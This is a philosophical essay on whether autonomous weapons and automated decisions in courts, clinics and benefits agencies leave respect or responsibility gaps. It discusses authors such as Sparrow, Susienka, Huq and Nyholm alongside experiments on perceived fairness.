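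Skerker and colleagues respond to a dilemma. If a weapon is simple, it is only a tool, and a person does the killing. If it can follow the rules of war, it must appreciate the value of life, so soldiers could give up their right not to be killed by it, as they do with one another. Skerker and colleagues accept the point about simple weapons. But they think a machine without any moral understanding could follow the rules as well as a soldier does, because it would identify targets more accurately and react faster. It would then do its own targeting without being able to have duties. This is a good answer, although their second premise is open to doubt, since Semler argues that moral understanding does not require feeling.

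The third premise is weaker. Even if the weapon cannot hold a permission, the officer does, and the argument depends on what that permission allows her to do. An accountant may run a client's papers through tax software, although software has no duties, because this is a normal way of doing what the client asked for. Soldiers might similarly have permitted enemy officers to attack them with any weapon that complies with the rules of war. Skerker and colleagues derive those rules partly from what benefits soldiers on both sides, and soldiers might well benefit if enemy weapons reliably recognised surrender. Skerker and colleagues could reply that we should interpret a permission to kill more narrowly than a permission to prepare a tax return, but they would need a further argument for this.

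The argument also rests on the moral equality of combatants, a disputed doctrine. Jeff McMahan has criticised it, and Barry and Christie defend only the view that the two sides sometimes have equal status. Skerker and colleagues model volunteers and set conscripts aside. They aim to explain why people recoil from killing by machine, and they say their explanation would work even if the doctrine were false. That is true, but it would not then show that people are right to recoil. One of the three authors admits to finding death by robot no more repellent than death by terrorist.

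### Contempt

Sparrow concludes that even if an officer does have a relationship with the people she kills through an autonomous weapon, it is a disrespectful one because of what sending a robot to kill someone means. He compares it to mutilating a dead enemy, which causes no suffering but is a war crime because it expresses contempt. What counts as mutilation varies between societies, so convention partly determines what is disrespectful. Sparrow thinks most people already believe that sending a robot to kill shows profound disrespect for human life. He thinks this justifies a treaty banning autonomous weapons as evil in themselves.

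The problem here is the contempt the officer expresses rather than a lack of recognition, so strictly speaking it is not a respect gap. The objection also holds when autonomous weapons are compared with older ones. Defenders of autonomous weapons say that a missile kills in the same way whether a helicopter pilot or an autonomous aircraft fires it. Sparrow answers that if the aircraft is the officer's means of killing, we have to judge the aircraft as well as the missile. Conventions also often treat similar things differently.

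Jenkins and Purves accept that public aversion counts against a weapon, but they point out that many things besides the moral truth sway public opinion. They do not think ethicists should defer to that opinion unless there is a real moral difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones. With Skerker, they add that other weapons and methods that people call evil in themselves, such as poison gas and starvation, cause needless suffering, but autonomous weapons don't have to.

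The philosopher Richard Dean gives convention a little more weight. He imagines an enemy whose religion teaches that copper contaminates the soul, and who asks us to use bullets without copper. If such bullets worked equally well, we would have some reason to use them, even if we thought the belief was superstition. But that reason would be easily outweighed if ordinary bullets would end the war sooner and with much less suffering. Dean distinguishes following conventions of respect from the deeper respect for persons that many philosophers consider the foundation of morality. He concludes that public revulsion provides a real but fairly weak reason against autonomous weapons.

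This seems right about copper, but the mutilation of corpses is a harder case. Convention determines what counts as mutilation, yet most of us would not let an army mutilate the dead for a modest military advantage. Using autonomous weapons may be different because people who mutilate the dead usually mean to insult them, whereas an army may want the weapons for their speed or accuracy. If so, Dean's reply succeeds against Sparrow's argument, but only because of the particular convention about these weapons.

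There is also little evidence that the convention exists. Sparrow relied on a 2013 survey in which 55 per cent of respondents opposed such weapons, but the survey did not cover their reasons, and some may have doubted that the technology would work. In a 2021 survey by Human Rights Watch, 61 per cent were opposed, and about two-thirds of these said the weapons would cross a moral line. That is roughly 40 per cent of all respondents, well short of a shared understanding. Sparrow accepts that the revulsion may fade as the weapons become familiar. If it does, using them would presumably no longer express contempt.

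### The dignity of civilians

Refusing to use autonomous weapons could lead to civilian deaths. Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, imagines an officer who needs to capture a position in a just war. The only soldiers available would probably attack civilians, but the officer also has autonomous weapons that distinguish civilians from combatants very accurately. Kahn thinks considerations of dignity permit the officer to use the weapons, and require it if capturing the position would also prevent atrocities. Jenkins and Purves similarly hold that sending autonomous weapons to reduce civilian deaths is consistent with respect if sending soldiers would be permissible.

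Kahn grants, for the sake of argument, that using autonomous weapons expresses contempt for enemy soldiers. He distinguishes two levels of dignity. Torture and enslavement violate basic dignity because they seriously damage a person's ability to direct their own life, while lesser affronts violate only non-basic dignity. He argues that failing to protect civilians violates basic dignity, but that expressing contempt for soldiers violates only non-basic dignity because it does not by itself damage their ability to direct their lives. Since preventing basic violations takes priority, he concludes that the officer should use the weapons.

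This is a strong reply to the argument about contempt, and Sparrow's position is close to it. In *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), his answer to Jenkins and Purves, he concedes that only the most hardline opponents would refuse to use an evil weapon no matter how many lives were at stake. But he says that using it would be a moral tragedy even if it saved lives.

Kahn's reply does not refute Skerker and colleagues' argument. If soldiers never gave up their right not to be attacked by machines, killing them with an autonomous weapon violates that right, which is far more serious than insulting them. Kahn would then have to weigh the wrong done to those soldiers against the harm to civilians, and he could no longer settle the question by distinguishing basic from non-basic dignity.

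### Law and policy

The ICRC separates objections that depend on the limits of technology from those that would apply however capable the weapons were, according to The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018). Much of the legal debate concerns the first kind. The principle of distinction forbids armies to target civilians or attack indiscriminately, and critics say autonomous weapons cannot reliably identify civilians. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that these critics misunderstand the principle and define the weapons too broadly.

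In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer warn against basing a ban on the principle of distinction, because the weapons would become acceptable once they could tell civilians from combatants. They would put human dignity first. Better engineering could not remove that objection, but it is much more disputed.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a United Nations convention whose members decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called such weapons "morally repugnant" in 2019 and later asked for a binding treaty by 2026. Governments had not agreed on one when 2026 began. An expert group was due to report to the convention's review conference that year on what an agreement might contain, leaving open whether it would be binding. The ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons that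 target people or whose effects are too unpredictable, and regulating the rest. A ban on targeting people fits the arguments about respect, which don't apply when a weapon destroys an unstaffed radar station.

In early 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that current AI systems were not reliable enough for this, and that without proper oversight they could not be trusted to show the judgment of trained soldiers. He also said that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence. His stated objection was therefore about reliability rather than a moral gap, and it would no longer apply if the systems became reliable enough. If Skerker and colleagues are right, soldiers attacked by such a weapon would have a complaint even if it never made a mistake.

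## Respect for people judged in courts, clinics and public offices

Susienka bases her case against automated decisions on the duties of judges and doctors, who have a relationship with the people they judge or treat. Soldiers usually have no such relationship with the people they attack. She leaves out weapons and driverless cars, partly because people often have only seconds to take control of them, whereas a court has time to consider a sentence.

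### Bearing the moral weight

Her main argument has five steps:

1. Judges and doctors owe recognition respect to the particular defendants and patients in their care.
2. When a decision will change someone's life, giving that respect requires a person to "bear the moral weight" of it.
3. An AI system cannot bear the moral weight.
4. If a judge or doctor hands the decision to an AI system, nobody bears it.
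5. The defendant or patient therefore goes without the respect that the judge or doctor owes, even if the decision is correct.

Someone bears the moral weight of a decision about another person when they endorse it as their own judgment, knowing what it will mean for that person's life. A judge who sentences a man to life in prison bears this weight if she has concluded that he should receive the sentence and has faced the fact that he may die there. If software chose the sentence and she reads it out without endorsing it, she is only reporting it. Susienka adds that the weight can also disappear when a community spreads it so thinly that no member notices bearing any.

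The second step can mean two things. Sometimes Susienka asks only for endorsement and awareness, which a calm judge could manage on a busy day. Elsewhere she also asks for feeling, saying that such decisions should not leave us cold. If feeling is necessary, an oncologist who has given bad news a thousand times and no longer feels much fails her patients, however careful and honest she is. That seems harsh. If it is not necessary, the oncologist passes, but a machine's lack of emotion no longer explains why it must fail. The machine would fail only if it could not understand what the decision means for the patient or could not take responsibility for it.

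Susienka expects critics to say that she has rigged the argument by assuming that AI systems are not agents. She answers that they may be agents of a basic kind but cannot take responsibility, because they lack self-consciousness, emotions, human bodies and human vulnerability. She cites Sparrow's view that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life of the person making it. She thus gives reasons why AI systems cannot take responsibility instead of ruling it out by definition, but she does not answer arguments like Semler's that moral agency does not require consciousness.

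She also asks whether, even if an AI system could bear the moral weight, people should pass it to something that lacks the obligations they have to one another. Better technology would not remove this objection, but the objection needs an account of which obligations matter.

### Fellow citizens

The philosopher John Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, compares using AI to diagnose cancer with using it to sentence criminals. He thinks accuracy may be all that matters in a diagnosis, and that it may make little difference whether a doctor or a machine produces it. But he argues that using a robot judge would sacrifice reciprocity among fellow citizens, which he considers central to the rule of law, even if the robot's sentences were less biased and more consistent than a human judge's. A human judge lives under the criminal law that she applies and could stand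 trial herself.

Citizenship cannot be quite the right condition. Judges of the Privy Council in London hear final appeals from several Caribbean countries whose laws they do not live under. People object to this arrangement, but not because they think the judges are no better than machines. Like the defendants, these judges could lose their freedom or their families, which is close to what Susienka means by shared vulnerability.

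Susienka applies her argument to doctors, whereas Tasioulas's example suggests that clinics are different. They may disagree less than it seems, because a diagnosis is a finding about what is wrong with a patient, while one of Susienka's examples, a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, is a decision about what to do for the patient. A disability claim involves both. An agency must find out whether a woman can walk fifty metres and judge whether her exhaustion the next day means other people owe her support. It could automate the finding and leave the judgment to a caseworker, though in many claims the finding will almost entirely determine the outcome.

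Tasioulas criticises Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein for treating bail decisions as predictions of whether the accused will flee or reoffend. This leaves out the seriousness of the charge and the effect of detention on the accused's dependants. When such considerations conflict, several decisions may be reasonable and none of them best, so some of the variation between judges may not be error. Tasioulas accepts that consistency matters too. A defendant may object to being kept in jail when another reasonable judge would have released him.

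These arguments are harder to extend to a benefits agency, where the claimant may never meet the person who decides. *Institutionalized respect in the algorithmic state* focuses instead on the relationship between citizens and the state, and argues that government use of AI can reduce the respect that institutions express towards citizens, even when citizens benefit materially. If the agency itself owes the claimant respect, that duty doesn't depend on a personal tie to a caseworker. But the agency could then show respect through humane rules, clear letters and quick corrections, without any one person bearing the weight of her case.

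### What happens to the deciders

Susienka also claims that handing grave decisions to AI degrades the people who would otherwise make them. She relies on John Dewey, who held that democracy needs every mature person to help form the values that people live by. When citizens feel shut out, they lose what he called "effective responsibility". She worries that people who leave decisions to AI will come to see themselves and others as having nothing to contribute. A single case does limited damage, but she thinks a general practice would change how people see one another.

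Replacing judges with software would also damage the law, because judges who have to apply a punishment to one person after another are repeatedly led to ask whether it is just. Susienka cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who says that in a free society any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. Her examples include people who refused to obey the Fugitive Slave Act in the United States, and juries that acquit because they think a law is wrong. If software had applied that Act accurately, nobody would have been in a position to refuse.

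Judges who sentence people can see problems with the law and question it. This is a good reason to keep people in courts, but it does not show that a judge who uses software loses any dignity, or that a human must decide every case. If judges sentenced one offender in five and software sentenced the rest, the judges might still see enough to keep questioning the law. The offenders sentenced by software could complain that nobody had recognised them, but that complaint is about respect for defendants rather than the dignity of judges. Most citizens have never decided anyone's sentence or benefit claim, except perhaps on a jury. A caseworker who spends her days refusing people under rules she cannot change may find that more degrading than losing the task to a machine.

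### Judging people as types

Susienka also objects that AI systems judge people by what is true of others like them. She imagines a system judging her by her postcode, what her parents did, or her statistical chance of recovery. She says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability, and that statistical judgments treat people as "kinds". A defendant could object in the same way to a human judge who followed a statistical table, so this objection needs to be considered separately from the one about who decides.

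Her remark about probability is too strong. A patient who learns that an operation cures nine in ten people with her condition has learned something useful about her own prospects. Human experts often reason this way. A doctor recognises an illness because she has seen it in other patients, and a caseworker may believe a claimant's account of her exhaustion because other people with the same illness have described it. The legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) points out in *A Right to a Human Decision* that a machine can use more than general data, and that a human might not look at individual evidence.

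Part of the complaint still stands. Huq discusses an example from the philosopher Martin Smith about a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend walks past and believes it is blue because it looks blue to her. If it later turns out that the screen was not blue, the owner can put the mistake down to chance, but the friend should wonder whether something is wrong with her eyes. An agency that refuses a woman because nine in ten people with her diagnosis can walk fifty metres is in the owner's position, since it would have refused her however far she could walk. A physical assessment is more like the friend's glance, because its result would probably have been different if she could not walk that far.

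Huq thinks this difference matters mainly for deterrence, because people have less reason to obey the law if the state will judge them by a group average anyway. On his view, deterrence is the state's concern and not the individual's. This seems to overlook the claimant's own interest in a decision that depends on her condition, which she would have even if there were nobody to deter. However, she can get such a decision from software that reads her assessment, but not from a caseworker who looks only at her diagnosis.

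Predictions are different, because no assessment can reveal what someone has yet to do. A judge deciding whether a man will commit a crime while on bail has to go by how similar people have behaved, or by a hunch. Huq sees no obvious objection to using general evidence here, since governments already use it to justify seat-belt laws and vaccination programmes. But those measures apply to everyone, whereas judges deciding bail lock up some people and release others.

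Software may also miss anything that does not fit its categories. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable data and exclude the rest, which changes the nature of the decision. A form that covers only how far the claimant can walk will leave out her day in bed. A human caseworker with the same form would miss it too, and language models can now process the letter in which she describes it, so the objection is weaker than it was. Solove and Matsumi also say that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms may never be able to handle, which is closer to Susienka's point about recognition.

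*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) describes a right to be an exception, which is one way to protect unusual people. Whether a rule respects this right depends on how far it takes account of the individual, how uncertain its results are, and how much harm it can do. By these measures, a benefits agency would owe a woman who may lose her income much more individual attention than a shop owes a customer whose taste in books it has guessed wrongly. The decision can still be automated, as long as someone or something checks whether the general rule fits the person.

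### Rules that people could endorse

The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham (2021) hold, in *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them*, that it is wrong to subject people to something unless it is permitted by principles they could all reasonably endorse. On their view, respect does not depend on who decides. They start from Kant's idea that people work out for themselves what matters in their lives, and add John Rawls's idea that reasonable people will accept fair terms of cooperation if others do. A person may therefore be able to endorse a principle that works against her, as long as it is fair.

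Their main example is IMPACT, a system that Washington, DC used to score its schoolteachers. The city fired roughly the lowest-scoring 2 per cent in 2010 and 5 per cent in 2011. A large part of many scores came from pupils' test results, although the American Statistical Association warns that teachers account for only about 1 to 14 per cent of the variation in such results. Rubel and colleagues apply four criteria:

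- **Reliability:** whether the system is consistently accurate.
- **Responsibility:** whether it judges people by things they are, and should be, responsible for.
- **Stakes:** how much people stand to lose.
- **Relative burden:** whether it weighs more heavily on some people arbitrarily or unjustifiably, or adds to a disadvantage they already have.

IMPACT does badly on all four. It was unreliable, it penalised teachers for the effects of their pupils' poverty, it could end careers, and it probably harmed teachers from minority groups most, since they tended to work in the poorest districts. If the city had shown each teacher her scores privately as advice, she might have been able to endorse the same system despite its errors.

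Rubel, Castro and Pham reach a similar verdict in *Algorithms and Autonomy* on the use of COMPAS to sentence Eric Loomis. Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. He denied any part in a shooting that happened shortly before. COMPAS rated him a high risk on every scale. Researchers associated with its maker put its accuracy at about 68 per cent. Its questionnaire asks defendants whether their parents separated and whether a relative has ever been in prison. Rubel and colleagues think defendants could more plausibly endorse COMPAS for the purposes its maker intended, such as deciding what treatment or supervision an offender needs.

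On this view, a head teacher who fired people based on the same scores, worked out by hand, would show them just as little respect, while using a better machine might show them enough. This fits the complaints of people like Alyson Perschke, a Washington teacher whose evaluators admired her lessons so much that they asked to film them. The part of her score based on test results lowered her overall rating to average. She objected that this part was unreliable, and a sympathetic official who endorsed the same number would not have satisfied her.

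The responsibility criterion suits dismissal and punishment better than benefits. Hardly anyone is responsible for a disabling illness, yet a benefits agency has to judge claimants by their illnesses. For benefits, the criterion should be whether the facts the agency uses are relevant to the claimant's need.

The test also leaves Susienka's question open. If people could reasonably refuse to endorse any principle that lets machines sentence them, machine sentencing fails the test however accurate it is. Someone would still have to explain why the refusal was reasonable, perhaps by appealing to the need for recognition. But Rubel and colleagues want people to compare their burdens with everyone else's. A defendant who insisted on a human judge might be unreasonable if human hearings kept other defendants in jail awaiting trial for another year. Recognition would then be one of several interests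 to weigh.

### A right to a human decision

Susienka concludes that people have a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases. She expects these to concern liberty, health and relationships, but wants the public to decide which cases qualify. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Tasioulas is developing new human rights for the age of AI, including this one. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Aristotle and AI* (2024) proposes a qualified version, which would prohibit AI systems from making certain decisions and allow people to opt out of others or appeal them.

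The form this right takes determines who gets a human decision. A prohibition gives every defendant a human judge, even those who would not have asked for one. An opt-out or an appeal helps only people who know about it and use it. An appeal could still answer Susienka's complaint if the person hearing it considered the case afresh, but the many claimants who never appeal would get no recognition from anyone.

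Susienka names Huq as an advocate of a right to a human decision, but Huq argues against it. He considers whether accuracy, people's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the character of state action, or the effects on society could justify the right, and finds that none does in general. He doubts that a human decision is always more dignified. In a welfare office or a busy criminal court, a powerful stranger may judge a person in minutes, go through her failings, and perhaps take a dislike to her, whereas a machine does not judge her in that way.

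Huq discusses the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious official looked into it. Huq argues against relying on human review, even though her case seems to support it. He says that people with money and education are more likely to appeal than people with good cases, and that helping Taylor alone would leave the faulty check in place for the next applicant. He would give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would include protections for due process, privacy and equality.

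His position is closer to Susienka's than this suggests, because he also thinks that machines should not make morally charged judgments. But his objection rests on a technical limit, so unlike hers, it would no longer apply if AI systems learned to make such judgments well.

Huq's hurried official poses a problem for Susienka because the official is human. A caseworker who refuses forty claims in a morning without thinking about them gives the claimants no more recognition than software would. If people have a right only to a decision by a human being, she satisfies it, but the claimants gain little. If they have a right to a decision by someone who bears its moral weight, many agencies already violate that right and would have to hire far more staff to respect it. Susienka could welcome that conclusion, since she worries that AI discourages governments from hiring and training people. But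 the case for keeping the present caseworkers would then depend on whether they improve.

A biased caseworker is worse, because she treats claimants with contempt as well as failing to recognise them. Software may have the same bias. But if the agency tests it carefully and finds none, officials who replace the caseworker because claimants deserve better are taking those claimants seriously as people, even though no official will consider each claim. Susienka fears that using AI for this reason means giving up on making people fairer. This is a reasonable worry about policy, but a claimant who needs the money this month cannot wait for the caseworker to become fairer.

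Some claimants would prefer the machine. A woman whom three assessors have disbelieved may be tired of trying to convince strangers, and a man may find it humiliating to describe his incontinence to anyone. Susienka does not want to stop people who want AI judges from having them, but she wants us to ask how they came to want them. She says the same of a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI. So on her view, people can waive the right. But a claimant can waive only the respect that the agency owes her, not the public's interest in having officials who still think about the rules they apply. Susienka's worry about deciders might therefore count against letting everyone choose the machine.

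### Experiments on perceived fairness

Researchers have tested how people react to decisions by algorithms, mostly by asking them to read short stories. Huq quotes a 2018 paper by Reuben Binns and colleagues, which reports that some people thought it inherently unfair for an algorithm to make an important decision from past data. Its title includes the complaint that this is "reducing a human being to a percentage".

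In *Medical AI and Human Dignity*, Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022) compared human and AI decisions about diagnosis and the allocation of medical resources, with outcomes that were either good or bad for the patient. Participants preferred human deciders and saw AI as dehumanising. Their ratings of respectful and dignified treatment depended more on who decided in the diagnosis cases and more on the outcome in the allocation cases. These findings fit poorly with Tasioulas's suggestion that patients may be indifferent to who diagnoses them. They fit Susienka's view of doctors better, though not her example of refused treatment.

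The most detailed evidence about courts comes from two experiments in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022). In the first, Americans read about John Smith, who seeks a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a short sentence for manslaughter, and always loses. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning behind the decision. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent.

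Participants rated the human proceedings as fairer. But a hearing improved the algorithm's ratings as well as the human's, even though John was speaking to a computer that transcribed his words. An algorithm that gave him a hearing or an understandable decision could seem as fair as a human judge who did not. Chen and colleagues explored the reasons for the gap in ratings between humans and algorithms, and found that beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of it than beliefs about whether the judge understood John or let him have his say.

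This is a problem for anyone who relies on intuitions about robot judges. Philosophers ask us to imagine a machine that decides as well as a person, and many of us still feel that something is missing. The participants were in a similar position, and their reaction seems to have come largely from doubts about the competence stipulated in the story. The analysis was exploratory, and reading about John is different from being on trial. Still, it supports the suspicion that some of our unease about accurate machines comes from doubting that they are accurate.

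A later study, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), added a human judge who consults an algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision. In two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration, with 7,651 participants, adding the judge eliminated the overall difference in perceived fairness, even when she barely examined the case. The difference disappeared among white and conservative participants but only shrank among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate. A judge who glances at a recommendation does not bear the moral weight of the sentence, so people can feel fairly treated in the same cases where Susienka thinks they are not.

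In *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach presented 4,250 people with decisions about refugee placement, daycare places and university admissions. Participants again thought automated decisions less fair than human ones, but sufficiently individualised reasons made decisions seem fairer. This suggests that people mind being treated as types, and that explaining a decision in terms of their own case can partly address that objection.

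People can prefer one decision-maker but rate another's decisions more favourably. *Ruled by robots* (2024) reports an online experiment on redistributing money in which over 60 per cent of participants chose an algorithm over a human to make the decision, and not because they feared human bias. Yet they rated human decisions more favourably. Unlike John Smith's readers, these participants had something at stake, and their ratings depended mainly on how much they stood to gain and on their ideas of fairness.

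People can also prefer human deciders without thinking highly of them. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), participants rated hiring decisions in general as somewhat unfair. On a scale where negative scores mean unfair, they gave an average of −0.54 for procedure and −0.10 for how employers treat applicants personally. Telling participants that hiring is unjust to marginalised groups lowered the procedure score only slightly (it explained about 1 per cent of the variation) and had no effect on the score for personal treatment.

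### Feeling disrespected

Being wronged is different from feeling wronged. A surgeon who mocks an unconscious patient disrespects her even if she never finds out. A racist patient may feel insulted when a Black doctor examines him, though the doctor has done nothing insulting. So even if every claimant felt respected by an agency's software, or every claimant felt humiliated by it, that would not settle whether Susienka is right that they were not respected.

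Feelings matter in other ways. Distress is bad in itself, and an agency that can easily prevent it should do so. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that people obey the law partly because they see it as fair, so a court that most people resent may work less well. Where convention partly determines what counts as an insult, as Sparrow argues it does with weapons, widely shared feelings are some evidence of what an act expresses. But giving way to public feeling can do harm. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, had an effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. According to Huq, the city dropped it under pressure from residents and went back to human judgment, which found such pipes far less often.

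Feelings about treatment also change, and people have often grown used to treatment that was wrong. Many wives once took it for granted that their husbands would control their property, but the law still failed to treat them as equals. Huq suspects that the wish for a human official may be little more than a matter of taste, and that what seems dehumanising to us will seem ordinary to our children. He may be right about our children, but their acceptance would not show that automated decisions treat people with respect.

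## Whether the gaps depend on how agency is defined

Arguments about gaps seem to treat software as enough of an agent to take a decision away from people, but not enough of one to answer for the decision or respect anybody. Königs, whom Champagne (2025) quotes, describes the usual view as holding that a system's autonomy cancels people's responsibility, yet the system is not "agent-like" enough to be responsible itself.

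Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, argues that a weapon either is a moral agent or it isn't, with no status in between. By a moral agent he means something that can guide itself by moral reasons, bear responsibility, and have rights or interests. If the weapon is not one, the people who made and used it are responsible for a harm to the extent that they should have foreseen it and could have acted differently. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, like any other unforeseeable malfunction. If the weapon is a moral agent, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy, and we may wrong it by switching it off or sending it to fight. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* he calls it incoherent to reject this choice, and potentially dangerous because engineers who think of a weapon as detached from human decisions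 may stop asking whether they are at fault.

The same dilemma applies to reasons and respect. If the benefits agency's software is a tool, then the agency refuses the claim, and its reasons and its respect for the claimant are what matter. If the software is a moral agent, it can itself act for good reasons and respect her. Nothing seems to be missing in either case.

But something can lack moral agency without being a tool, as a toddler does. So even if the software is not a moral agent, it does not follow that some person supplied what it lacks. The agency that bought the software may have had excellent reasons for buying it even if no one there had a reason to refuse this woman.

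Even a machine that weighs reasons as well as a person does might not be responsible for what it does. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* that robots cannot be responsible, because products of engineering lack the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires. But they need to explain why engineering rules out responsibility when a human upbringing, which nobody chooses either, does not.

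### Agents that cannot be responsible

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, gives the in-between status a name. "Merely minimal agents" can form beliefs, decide and act, but cannot be responsible for what they do. His examples are autonomous weapons, computer programs and organised groups. He uses "decide" in the thin sense in which a driverless car decides to stop at a traffic light. On his account, there is a responsibility gap when:

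1. a merely minimal agent does something;
2. nobody is responsible for it;
3. a human being who did the same thing would be responsible.

This category is coherent, since many animals belong to it. Himmelreich notes that his definition therefore covers what animals do. A wild bear that kills a hiker meets all three conditions, but few people would say that the death leaves a responsibility gap. He hesitates to call such gaps bad in themselves, and assumes only for the sake of argument that they are bad in the case of weapons.

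The first condition excludes floods and landslides, but it does not distinguish the bear from the weapon. A more important difference may be that nobody sent the bear. An army sends a weapon to do what a soldier would otherwise have done, and the soldier could have answered for it. If this explains why we object to the weapon, it is unclear why the weapon must have beliefs.

Misselhorn defends the in-between category more firmly, and considers agency without responsibility the central feature of AI systems. In her example, the developers of a chess program do not directly determine its moves, and it plays far better than they do, so she thinks it is wrong to call the moves their decisions. The software does determine every move, but the laws of nature might also determine everything people do, and she does not think this would stop people from being agents.

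The chess program shows that developers do not choose what their software does on each occasion, but they may still be responsible for it. If somebody wired a chess program to a bomb that exploded whenever the program captured a queen, we would not accept his inability to predict the game as an excuse.

Misselhorn also thinks a machine can be a moral agent in a functional sense if it recognises morally relevant facts as such and responds appropriately. But she says this status depends on human purposes and interpretations. If a chatbot that helps people in a mental crisis kept running after humanity died out, it would no longer be a moral agent, but the last surviving human still would be. A status that depends on how people interpret a machine can hardly reduce anyone's responsibility for using it. Her main objection to autonomous weapons does not depend on this status. She argues that killing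 in war is at most permissible and never a duty, so a person must decide whether to do it and take responsibility for that decision.

Whether we call software an agent depends heavily on how we define agency. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, compares two definitions. On the "mechanistic" view, which she takes from Christian List and Philip Pettit, an agent represents its surroundings, has goals, and acts on its surroundings to achieve those goals. A language model may well qualify. On the "volitional" view, an agent makes decisions according to its own desires, and Dai thinks AI systems do not qualify. She argues that we cannot hold them responsible even on the mechanistic view, because List and Pettit also require a responsible agent to have enough control to act on its moral judgments. If she is right, whom we can blame does not depend on which of these definitions we choose.

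Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replaces a single scale of agency with five measures: how far something pursues goals, works without intervention, affects the world directly, plans ahead, and acts for reasons. Something can rank high on some of these and low on others. A person with locked-in syndrome can plan and act for reasons but can hardly affect the world without help. A cat is highly autonomous in Dung's sense, because it acts unprompted and learns new preferences, but we do not blame it for killing a robin. Robillard's claim that responsibility grows with autonomy is therefore plausible only if "autonomy" already includes responding to moral reasons. Software could do well on Dung's first four measures and badly on the fifth, so the in-between status is possible, but whether it creates a gap is a further question.

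### Machines that work with people

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) accepts that machines are agents but denies that they act independently. A robot that searches a room for objects and puts them in a bucket has a basic kind of agency. A driverless car does more because it follows traffic rules while pursuing its goal, supervised by someone who can take over or correct it. But it cannot understand criticism and respond by defending or changing what it does, which Nyholm considers necessary for responsible agency.

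Nyholm compares the car to a small child. A girl who plays with her toys while her father watches is doing something of her own. If he tells her to rake the leaves and checks that she does it properly, they are working together, even if she does most of the raking. A car does not choose to go to the shops, and a military robot does not choose its mission, so Nyholm thinks both are like the girl raking leaves. If an adult takes a child along to rob a bank and the child holds the gun, the adult is responsible.

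Nyholm applies this to two crashes in 2016. One of Google's cars hit a bus, and Google accepted some responsibility. A man died when his Tesla, driving on autopilot, failed to detect a truck, and Tesla said the customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm would ask who was supervising the car, who could have stopped it, whose preferences it followed, who was best placed to observe it, and who understood roughly how it worked. He would also consider who owned the car and what each person's role was. He admits it can be very hard to divide responsibility between an owner and a manufacturer, but this is a different problem from having nobody to hold responsible.

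A car may not really collaborate with its passenger, since it doesn't care about reaching the shops. This makes little difference, because people are also responsible for how they use instruments. Nyholm points out that someone who chooses to use a dangerous device run by a randomising algorithm can be responsible for the harm it does, even though she cannot predict or control it. He thinks a responsibility gap could arise only if the machine had significant autonomy.

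Even then, autonomy may not help. Suppose two weapons hit the wrong target equally often, one because it chooses partly at random and the other because it forms beliefs and makes decisions. A commander who knows this takes the same risk with either. If she sent a soldier, some of the responsibility might pass to him, because he can bear it. The weapon with beliefs can't bear any, so it is hard to see how it could take any away from her.

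Nyholm's idea of supervision is broad enough to include engineers who update a car's software when they are unhappy with how it drives. A benefits agency that checks its refusal rates every month and adjusts its software would be supervising that software in much the same way. This is enough to make the managers answerable for the software, but it does not mean that anyone looked at a particular claim. Nyholm accepts that there could be real gaps if people completely lost control of their machines.

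### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that responsibility gaps cannot exist. They define such a gap as a case in which an artificial agent does something for which blame is fitting, although no human being can be blamed. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. Nobody can have a reason to do the impossible.
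3. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone.
4. So blame cannot be fitting when there is nobody to blame.

This seems to count against their definition, unless we can blame the machine instead. But Sparrow can say that an army should not arrange its killing so that nobody will be responsible for it, without saying that blame is fitting after the aircraft in his example bombs the surrendering soldiers. Similarly, "there should be a lifeguard on this beach" can be true as a criticism of the people who run the beach, even when nobody there is able to do the job.

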